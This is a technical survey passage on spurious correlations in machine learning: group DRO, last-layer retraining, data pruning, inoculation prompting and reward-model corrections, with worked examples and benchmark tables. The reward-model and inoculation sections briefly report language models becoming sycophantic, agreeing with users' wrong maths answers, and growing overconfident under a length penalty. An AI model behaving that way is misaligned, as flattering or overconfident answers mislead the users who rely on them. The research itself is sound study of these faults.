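Language models can now write the new versions. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), sentiment classifiers trained with the models' rewrites did better than those trained with the crowd workers' rewrites on most tests with texts from other sources.

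### Giving the model a written explanation

An expert can also write a sentence explaining a label. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) describe three ways to use such explanations. A developer can train the model to produce them, use them to constrain the model's weights (as Ross and colleagues' penalty does with masks), or add them to the model's input. Hase and Bansal considered the last option the most promising.

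An explanation written for the example being tested can give away the answer. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a caption about a baby implies "A blonde baby," contradicts it, or does neither. The explanation "Not all babies are blonde" practically gives the answer, "neither". The system therefore retrieves explanations written for similar training examples and adds those to the input.

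The first test used an artificial task, which made it possible to control what the explanations contained. Each input is a list of 20 numbers, and the label depends on whether one number appears more often than another, such as whether there are more 80s than 40s. The first number is a code that stands for two pairs of numbers, and the second determines which pair to compare. The explanation gives the code and both pairs. With 5,000 training examples and 500 codes, RoBERTa reached about 62% accuracy without explanations and over 98% with them. With ten times as many examples but no explanations, it reached only 87%.

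The other pair of numbers is a spurious feature that a model might compare by mistake. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal replaced the full explanation with just the pair that determined the label. Accuracy was only about 75%, although the change should have made the task easier. A model would get that score by answering "yes" whenever either pair met the condition, so the model had probably failed to tell the pairs apart. Accuracy was this low even when the spurious pair agreed with the label only half the time in training, where full explanations gave over 99%. When the two pairs always agreed in training, full explanations also gave only about 75%.

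Hase and Bansal point out that people can easily misjudge how a model will interpret an explanation. A person would take two numbers at the end of the list as a hint, but the model treated them much like the other numbers. Naming the core feature helps only if the model has learned what such a statement means.

Hase and Bansal found no significant improvement on three existing datasets with human explanations. With over half a million explained sentence pairs, accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 91.1% without the explanations. On one of the other datasets, doubling the ordinary training data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples added 1.3 points. These datasets test general accuracy, so the results don't rule out that explanations could help correct a known spurious correlation. Hase and Bansal also list several conditions for retrieval to work, including that an explanation must tell the model something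 it couldn't easily infer from the input and must be relevant to other examples.

### Instructions and examples in prompts

Hase and Bansal expected models to learn to interpret explanations during pretraining, and large language models now follow written instructions well. A moderator can state in the prompt that mentioning a group isn't hateful in itself, without supplying a word list or retraining the model. For many text tasks, writing such instructions has replaced the methods above.

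However, prompts can introduce their own spurious correlations. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys what happens when a prompt includes a few worked examples. If all the examples that mention cities are negative, a model may label a new sentence negative because it mentions another city. It may also rely on writing style, or on words that two sentences share. Some preferences, such as favouring the first or last answer in a list, don't depend on the examples. Several studies in the survey found larger models more prone to these faults, possibly because they learn more from the examples, including their accidental patterns. The survey covers models up to GPT-4, so newer ones may behave differently. An expert who suspects an accidental pattern in the examples can add others that break it, which is much less work than collecting a new training set.

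### Naming the unwanted feature during fine-tuning

An instruction can keep a language model from learning a flaw in its fine-tuning data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. They reversed this correlation in the test data.

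Adding an instruction to rate reviews higher if they mention ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, probably because the instruction already accounts for the pattern, which makes the model less likely to learn it as a general rule. Instructions that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well. This placebo test shows that the content of the expert's input mattered.

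The wording of the instruction also matters. In another experiment, the researchers tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to maths problems. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues recommend trying several instructions on the untrained model and choosing the one that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. For the restaurant reviews, this measure correlated at 0.90 with how well an instruction worked. The developer still has to know what the spurious feature is.

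### Reward models

Developers also train language models with a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score responses. Reward models often favour long answers and sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree with them. Recent methods try to correct these named features in several ways:

- *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the parts of the reward model's representation that reflect quality from those that don't. Its scores for maths answers hardly varied with length.
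- *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reduces the influence of flattery, and tests the result on answers that are flattering but wrong.
- *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds pairs of equally good responses to the training data, choosing them by how they affect reliance on a spurious feature.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates some examples that change what makes an answer good and others that change only irrelevant details, without requiring anyone to name the spurious feature. The method outperformed strong alternatives on a standard benchmark.

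Correcting one named feature can cause problems in others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each word fragment in the response. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither of these changes appeared when they trained the model without the penalty, so the penalty caused them.

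The usual tests can miss this because they score the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. The language model then learns to write different responses, and the reward model may give higher scores to some other irrelevant feature in them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on the fixed set alone can distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the problem. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to tell which had happened. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train the language model or select its responses, then measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting responses.

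## Removing a known correlation from the training data

Once an expert has named a spurious feature, a developer can also remove the correlation from the training data. The developer can erase the feature from each example, delete examples that contain it, change how much weight each group of examples gets, or add examples that break the correlation.

### A small example

Suppose a training set has 100 waterbirds, 95 on water and 5 on land, and 100 landbirds, 95 on land and 5 on water. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, measure the strength of such a link by comparing how common a background $a$ is within a class $y$ with how common it is overall:

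$$B(y,a) = \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

Water appears behind 95% of the waterbirds and in 50% of all the pictures, so $B = 0.95/0.5 = 1.9$. A value of 1 means the background doesn't help predict the class. The table shows how each change affects the waterbirds (the effects on landbirds are symmetric).

| Change | On water | On land | Different images in total | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5 | 200 | 1.9 |
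| Delete some matching images | 20 | 5 | 50 | 1.6 |
| Delete until the groups are equal | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Resample | 50 draws | 50 draws | 200 | 1.0 |
| Add mismatched images | 95 | 95 | 380 | 1.0 |

Deleting three quarters of the images only lowers $B$ to 1.6, and deleting enough to remove the correlation completely leaves 20 of the 200. Resampling keeps all 200, but each waterbird on land appears about ten times per pass through the data and each waterbird on water about once every two passes. Reweighting has the same effect on average, because it multiplies the loss on each mismatched image by 19, so that five of them count as much as 95 matching ones. Neither resampling nor reweighting adds information about what waterbirds on land look like, and a large network can memorise the five examples.

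On the real Waterbirds dataset, deleting images until the four groups are the same size leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for training on a balanced subset like this, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training on all the images. So few images were probably enough because the network had already learned general visual features from ImageNet.

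### What each option requires

| Option | What the developer needs to know | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the feature | Where it is in each image | It is part of the object, like size |
| Delete every image with the feature | Which images have it | All the images in a class have it |
| Delete until the groups are equal | The group of every training image | A group is empty or tiny |
| Resample or reweight | The group of every training image | A group is empty |
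| Add examples | The true class of each new example | Nobody can collect or make them |

If the training set had no waterbirds on land, resampling and reweighting could not help. Deleting every image with the spurious feature can still work when a group is empty. For example, deleting the PASCAL horse pictures that have a source tag would break the link between tag and horse, even if no other pictures had the tag. In Decoy MNIST, every image has a patch, so the developer has to erase the patches or add new images, such as the generated counterexamples described earlier.

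Collecting group labels often takes the most work. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods into those that need group labels for the training data, those that need them only for the validation data, and a few that need none. *Just Train Twice* is in the second category and uses the validation labels only to choose settings. It trains a first model, treats the examples that model gets wrong as likely exceptions to the spurious correlation, and gives them more weight when training a second model.

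An expert can also supply the labels indirectly. Concept DRO (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a small set of pictures, from any source, that illustrate the spurious feature. It estimates each training image's group from its similarity to those pictures, then trains on the estimated groups. A tool called Clarify lets a person describe the feature in words instead.

### Training on the worst group

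Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the weights during training according to how well the model is doing on each group. It minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.05 on the matching groups in the small example and 2.0 on the mismatched ones, while a second model has a loss of 0.3 on every group. The first model's average loss is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 2.0 ≈ 0.15, which is lower than the second's 0.3, so ordinary training selects the first. Group DRO selects the second because its worst group loss is 0.3 instead of 2.0.

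Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step, it multiplies a group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the model using those weights. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

With the usual settings, group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which stayed at 41.1%. A network that has memorised its training set has a loss near zero on every group, so group DRO has no high-loss group to focus on. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly, by ending training early or making weight decay 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual. With strong weight decay, group DRO reached 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds. Ordinary training with the same weight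 decay reached only 37.8% and 21.3%, so the regularisation didn't help by itself.

Small groups are easier to memorise, so the researchers also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.89 for a group of five images and 0.21 for a group of 95. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

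After more tuning, group DRO scored 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Fixed weights based on group size scored 88.0%, 83.3% and 64.8%. On MultiNLI, the fixed weights did worse than ordinary training (66.4%), apparently because they put too much emphasis on the rarest group and made the network less accurate on the others.

### Why erasing the background led to last-layer retraining

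Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of erasing the spurious feature. They replaced the Waterbirds backgrounds with plain grey and compared networks trained on these pictures with networks trained on pictures with backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
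| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Erasing the backgrounds from the training images barely helped on ordinary photographs, raising accuracy from 73.8% to 75.2%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds has no chance to learn to ignore real ones. A developer who wants to remove a feature from the training images should therefore either erase it from new images too or replace it in the training images with random alternatives instead of a blank.

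More surprisingly, the second and third rows show that a network trained with a perfect correlation still classified 94% of the worst group correctly once the background was removed. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in its final decision.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) corrects only that final decision:

1. Train the network as usual, with the spurious correlation in the data.
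2. Discard the last layer, which turns the network's features into a prediction, and freeze everything before it.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set with equal groups, preferably of images the network hasn't seen.

Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new layer on ten random balanced subsets of the validation data and averaged the results. The next table shows the worst-group accuracy they reported on the standard benchmarks.

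| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| *Just Train Twice* | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Deletion to equal groups | Training and validation | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

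DFR did about as well as group DRO with far fewer labels, and refitting one layer takes minutes. However, DFR reduces average accuracy, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds.

The method depends on the network having learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. They couldn't reliably recover the vehicle from the network's features when the digit always matched it in training, but they could when as little as 1% of the data were exceptions. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network may also discard useful features before its last layer. Their version of the method, which chooses features from all the layers, significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

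Retraining one layer also can't fully change what a large model relies on. When images combined one object's shape with another object's texture, an ImageNet network classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their original textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

### Where these methods stand in 2025 and 2026

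Group DRO and DFR are still the standard baselines, but later work has made their limits clearer. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. They found that better group balance explained most of the gains. When the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training. Their experiments didn't support their initial hypothesis that the network's features behave differently on images it hasn't seen.

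This also explains some methods that seem to work without group labels. For example, automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to $\exp(-\gamma \hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the first model's confidence in the correct class, and also adjusts for class size. Suppose $\gamma = 4$ and the model gives the correct class 95% for a waterbird on water but 20% for one on land. The second picture gets about 20 times the weight of the first, close to the factor of 19 that would balance the groups in the small example. The method gives more weight to the right pictures only if the ones the model gets wrong are the ones that break the correlation.

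Both methods become less reliable when exceptions are very rare. In most of Delzer and Bender's tests, a balanced set made from the training data has only 32 images. Choosing settings is also hard, because with two validation images per small group, the measured accuracy for each group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy for DFR of 81.2% on Waterbirds and 85.1% on CelebA, compared with the published 92.9% and 88.3%. The study refitted the last layer on features from a deliberately simple training set-up and used a different evaluation set, so this isn't a failed replication. The lower scores do suggest that developers who apply DFR to a less carefully trained network may fall well short of the published results. Robust methods still helped overall: across the study's settings, worst-group accuracy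 ranged from 20% to 84% with ordinary training, while the averages for the robust methods ranged from 63% to 95%.

### Deleting the hardest examples

All the methods so far treat the images within a group as interchangeable. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that a few of these images cause most of the model's reliance on the spurious correlation. They scored the difficulty of each example early in training as $\lVert p - y \rVert_2$, the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. With two classes, an example scores 0.14 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 90%, and 1.13 if the probability is 20%.

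They then drew a line through 100 pictures of one class in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. This was 2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set. When they chose the 100 easiest pictures, the network learned to ignore the line. When they chose the 100 hardest, and test pictures of another class had the line, the network assigned nearly all of them to the first class. The network can classify an easy picture of a truck from the truck itself, so the line adds little. If the truck is hard to make out, training reduces the loss most easily by using the line.

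The effect was just as strong in text. The researchers added the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions in a version of MultiNLI without other negation words. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% without the added word, 55.2% when it was added to the 100 easiest examples, and 1.0% when it was added to the 100 hardest.

Deleting a small part of the training data may be enough to reduce a model's reliance on a spurious correlation. In a test with CelebA, half of the men in the training set wore glasses and none of the women did, so the network tended to misclassify women with glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the pictures of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on those women, while removing the easiest 97% didn't help.

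A developer who doesn't know the spurious feature can't pick out the men with glasses. Mulchandani and Kim therefore also removed the hardest examples of each class, whatever they contained. This raised worst-group accuracy in the CelebA test. On Hard ImageNet, where dog sleds and skis share snowy backgrounds, removing a small share of the hardest pictures reduced the number of dog sleds misclassified as skis. They plotted these results without exact figures, but they didn't tune any settings, which makes the gains more convincing.

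The method works only when the spurious feature is about equally common among easy and hard examples. In Waterbirds, the background is such a strong clue that pictures with the usual background are easy, and the hardest ones are mostly exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. Deleting these exceptions would strengthen the correlation. For such datasets, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels and remove the hardest examples only from the groups that match the spurious correlation. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds and 75.9% on MultiNLI.

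They somewhat overstate these results by calling them state of the art. Group DRO scored higher on MultiNLI (77.7%), and their comparison lists it at 86.0% on Waterbirds instead of the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with full tuning. They also left out the version of DFR that uses held-out data, which scored 92.9%. Their finding about which examples cause a model to learn the spurious correlation is more useful. *Better than Balancing*, a 2023 paper, had used a related approach, estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's reliance on the spurious feature and removing those that contributed most.

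### Keeping the hardest examples

Many developers delete training data just to save computing time. In *DROP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found that existing ways of choosing what to delete can produce highly biased classifiers. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested how this choice affects reliance on spurious features, using ten datasets, five ways of scoring examples and several rules for selecting examples by score. One of the scores was the difficulty score that Mulchandani and Kim used.

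They recommend the opposite, keeping the hardest examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy for five of the datasets after training on 40% of the data, chosen with that score.

| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% | 72.0% |
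| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

Keeping the hardest examples beat random selection on six of the ten datasets, tied on one and did worse on three. The Waterbirds result fits Mulchandani and Kim's explanation, since the hardest pictures there include many of the exceptions. On CelebA, keeping the easiest pictures did much better, so keeping the hardest is risky on a dataset nobody has examined.

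Keeping the hardest examples also fails when the developer keeps very little data, because mislabelled and highly unusual examples then make up a large share of the training set. When training on only 2% or 5% of Waterbirds, skipping the hardest 3% before choosing examples improved worst-group accuracy, even though it strengthened the correlation between bird and background. Another test compared small training sets with the same group sizes but different pictures. Choosing the hardest pictures within each group gave worse results than choosing at random, so equal group sizes do not guarantee a robust model.

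Scores based on how far an image lies from typical images in a pretrained model's representation hardly changed the strength of the correlation on realistic datasets. This makes them safer for a developer who only wants to save computing time, but they won't remove a correlation.

An expert who knows the spurious feature can determine whether to delete the hardest images by looking at a few hundred of them. If most contradict the spurious correlation, the developer should keep the hardest images. If the feature is as common among them as in the rest of the data, deleting them may help.

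### SpuriVerse: training against many correlations at once

These methods are impractical for a model trained on billions of pictures and captions from the web, because no expert can label the groups and there is no single task for which to define them. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues instead collected spurious correlations from the mistakes of such models, then tested whether training against some of them helps with others.

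1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, and it got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that might come from a spurious feature. People reviewed these and kept 194.
3. For each one, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all of them.
4. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the pictures with the feature.

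In one example, a person holds an umbrella on a sunny day, and the model answers that it is raining. The third and fourth steps matter because they test the suspected feature by editing it, instead of trusting GPT-4o's explanation of its own mistake.

Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, scored highest of the 15 models on the 124 original questions, with 35.0%. The best closed model, o4-mini, scored 33.9%, and guessing would give 40.7%. The models scored between 68% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Scores below chance are less alarming than they look, because the researchers chose questions with a tempting wrong answer that GPT-4o had already picked. The generated pictures are a fairer test for the other models, and the best score on them was 50.5%. The models tested included o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are well behind the models available in late 2026, so these scores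 don't show how current models perform.

Asking a model to name possible spurious features before answering raised GPT-4o's score from 16.1% to 41.9% and Qwen's from 37.9% to 51.6%. Fine-tuning helped more. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the generated pictures for 70% of the correlations and tested them on the original questions for another 20% (about 25 questions).

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen: unseen correlations | Qwen: ordinary questions | Llama: unseen correlations | Llama: ordinary questions |
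|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Pictures with spurious features | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Both | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

The second row is a control. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions did little, so the gain to 78.4% came from the kind of pictures used, not from extra practice with the format. Memorising particular features can't explain the gain either, because the test correlations were new to the models.

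Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn a general skill of ignoring misleading features, and that they lose accuracy on ordinary questions because they normally depend on such features. But the fine-tuned models may instead have learned to reject the obvious answer. In the fine-tuning pictures, the most prominent feature suggests a wrong answer, so rejecting that answer always works during fine-tuning. On ordinary questions the obvious answer is usually right, so this rule would lower accuracy, and accuracy did fall for both models. The training data would then have replaced many spurious correlations with a new one. Mixing in ordinary questions recovered about half of the lost accuracy but reduced the gain. Testing the models on pictures in which the prominent feature points to the correct answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

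## When removing a spurious feature makes a model worse

Removing a spurious feature often lowers average accuracy somewhat, as with last-layer retraining on Waterbirds. Researchers already knew of two reasons. The core features may be too noisy or incomplete to determine the label, so that even the best possible model would use the spurious feature. The removal may also damage the core features, as projection can. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) showed that removal can lower accuracy even when neither reason applies.

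### A feature that fills a gap in the training data

Their example has two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which fully determine the target $y$. The spurious feature $s$ also depends on them, so it adds no information:

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

The only training example is $z = (1, 0)$, with $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many different weights fit it. For a linear model like this one, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights:

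- Without $s$, the model learns the weights (2, 0), with a sum of squares of 4.
- With $s$, it puts a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, with a sum of squares of only 2.

Substituting the formula for $s$ shows how the second model treats $z_2$:

$$\hat y = z_1 + s = z_1 + (z_1 + \alpha z_2) = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

The model with $s$ behaves as if it had learned the weights (2, α), although $z_2$ was zero in training. The true weight on $z_2$ is 2, so on a test example with $z_2 = 1$, the squared error is $(2-\alpha)^2$ with $s$ and 4 without it. Removing $s$ therefore raises the error exactly when α is between 0 and 4. For example, removal raises the error from 0 to 4 at α = 2 and cuts it from 16 to 4 at α = −2.

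Removing a spurious feature can hurt some groups and help others in the same model. Suppose there is a third core feature, the target is $2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$, and $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. After training on (1, 0, 0), the model with $s$ has effective weights of (2, 2, −2) on the core features. Removing $s$ changes the last two to zero, which hurts groups that vary mainly in $z_2$ and helps those that vary mainly in $z_3$.

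### The general condition

Khani and Liang prove a condition under which removing $s$ from any linear model of this kind hurts a group. When test examples vary in ways that training examples didn't, there is an ideal weight on $s$ that would minimize the group's error from that variation. Removal hurts the group if the model's actual weight has the same sign as the ideal weight and is less than twice its size. In the first example, the actual weight is 1 and the ideal weight is 2/α, so removal hurts when α is between 0 and 4, as before.

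A developer can't check this condition using the training data alone, because the ideal weight depends on information missing from the training data. It also differs between groups, so an improvement in one group doesn't imply an improvement in another.

### Why balancing is not enough

One might expect a model to ignore a spurious feature that is unrelated to the target in the training data. Another of Khani and Liang's examples shows that it may not. The target is $z_1 + z_3$, and there are two training examples:

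| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | $s$ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Here $s$ is the same for both targets, so it can't help tell them apart. But the model still gives it a weight of 1/3, because weights of 2/3 on $z_1$, −1/3 on $z_2$ and 1/3 on $s$ have a smaller sum of squares than a weight of 1 on $z_1$ alone.

The model's weight on $s$ affects predictions when $z_3$ varies. If $s$ rises by 1 when $z_3$ does, the model in effect gives $z_3$ a weight of 1/3. This is closer than zero to the true weight of 1, so removing $s$ makes predictions about $z_3$ worse. If $s$ falls by 1 when $z_3$ rises by 1, removing $s$ makes them better. Balancing fixes the relationship between $s$ and the target, but the effect of removing $s$ also depends on how $s$ and the target relate to the other features.

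Balancing a dataset by deleting examples also leaves less data to train on. *When More is Less* (2023) balanced how common a disease was in data from two hospitals. This often, but not always, improved worst-group performance. It helped more consistently when the balanced and unbalanced training sets were the same size.

### Average accuracy and robustness

Khani and Liang then tested small non-linear or text models on three tasks, with 1,000 labelled images or 500 labelled comments:

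- **Double-MNIST** places two digits side by side. The model has to classify the left one, and the spurious feature is the label of the right one, which matches 90% of the time.
- **CelebA** asks whether a person is wearing lipstick. The spurious feature is whether they are wearing earrings.
- **Toxic comments** uses 17 identity terms as spurious features, and removal replaces them with a neutral token.

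In the image tasks, the spurious feature was a separate input alongside the picture, and removing it meant leaving that input out. The table also gives robust accuracy, the share of examples a model classifies correctly whatever value the spurious feature takes. For a model without the feature, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. The last column gives results for a remedy described below.

| Examples | Share | With the feature | With the feature: robust | Without it | Self-training |
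|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST: all | 100% | 92.7% | 47.3% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Same digits | 90% | 96.6% | 49.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Different digits | 10% | 53.4% | 24.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| CelebA: all | 100% | 83.5% | 66.7% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 58.7% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
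| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 76.4% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Toxic comments: all | 100% | 90.1% | 74.9% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

Removal lowered average accuracy by about one point or less on each task but raised robust accuracy by 14 to 45 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1%, though accuracy for people wearing both lipstick and earrings fell by almost 11 points. Whether removal made this model worse depends on whether the link between lipstick and earrings holds where the model is used. The photographs still show the earrings, so the model may still rely on them, which robust accuracy doesn't measure.

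The trade-off was more worrying in the toxicity results, where accuracy on comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points for harmless comments but fell by 40 points for toxic ones. As with the hate-speech classifiers, removing the term also removed some of the evidence of real attacks. The labels were also unreliable. For example, annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

On Double-MNIST, the difference between the two models shrank as the training set grew, so the effect is mainly a problem when training data are scarce. However, even a large dataset can cover a rare group poorly.

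### Keeping the accuracy without the feature

Khani and Liang's remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled data. A developer trains one model with the spurious feature, uses it to label the unlabelled examples, then trains a second model without the feature on both the original and the newly labelled examples. In the first example, the model trained with $s$ labels new inputs as $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. With enough of them, the second model learns the weights (2, α) without $s$.

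In the linear case, the second model copies all of the first one's predictions, including its mistakes. On the image tasks, self-training recovered most or all of the lost average accuracy. It also kept nearly all of the improvement for people wearing only earrings on CelebA, but lost most of the improvement for different digits on Double-MNIST, so a developer should check each group after self-training.

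### How reliance moves to another feature

Suppose $z_1$ and two spurious features all equal 1 in the only training example, and the target is 2. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 on each of the three. If a developer removes one spurious feature, the weights on $z_1$ and the other spurious feature each rise to 1, because they must still sum to 2. Khani and Liang found a small effect of this kind on CelebA. Removing hair colour as an input lowered accuracy for people wearing only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%.

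Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found much larger effects with UrbanCars, a dataset of composite pictures. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. They gave correction methods labels for one or both of these spurious features. The accuracies below are calculated from the average accuracy and the gaps they reported.

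| Method | Labels used | Unusual background only | Unusual object only | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | Background | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | Object | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO | Both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Deletion to equal groups | Background | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Deletion to equal groups | Object | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
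| Last-layer retraining | Background | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |

Every correction for a single feature lowered accuracy on pictures where only the other feature was unusual. The largest drop came from balancing the objects, which cut accuracy from 82.3% to 32.9% when only the background was unusual. But accuracy on pictures where both were unusual rose every time, so a developer who looked only at the worst group could miss these drops.

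Methods that infer the groups automatically had the same problem. After one pass through the data, an ordinary model relied mostly on the background, and after two it relied about equally on the background and the object. *Just Train Twice* therefore reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object when its first model had trained for one pass, and did the reverse when it had trained for two.

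Li and colleagues also reported this effect on ImageNet, where many pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding the watermark to test pictures raised a model's accuracy on cartons, and training on pictures with altered textures increased this gain from 30 to 36 percentage points. With 50 test pictures of cartons, the difference is only three pictures, so the UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence.

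Their own method trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, plus a classifier that weights each layer's output. On UrbanCars, accuracy was within 6 points of the 96.7% average even when both spurious features were unusual. The developer has to know which spurious features to alter but doesn't need labels for them.

### Why the worst group can improve while others get worse

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this pattern with a simplified linear model. Each feature adds its strength to the total if it supports the right answer and subtracts it if it doesn't. The model is right if the total is positive. Suppose the car has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 1.5:

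| Unusual feature | Nothing removed | Object removed | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| Object | 2 + 3 − 1.5 = 3.5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Both | 2 − 3 − 1.5 = −2.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |

The object happens to offset a misleading background in these pictures, so the model gets them wrong when the object is removed. The lowest total still rises, from −2.5 to −1, and Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy never falls in this model.

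Removing the background instead makes every total positive, even though the model still uses the object. A developer therefore only needs to remove enough spurious features for the core feature to outweigh those that remain.

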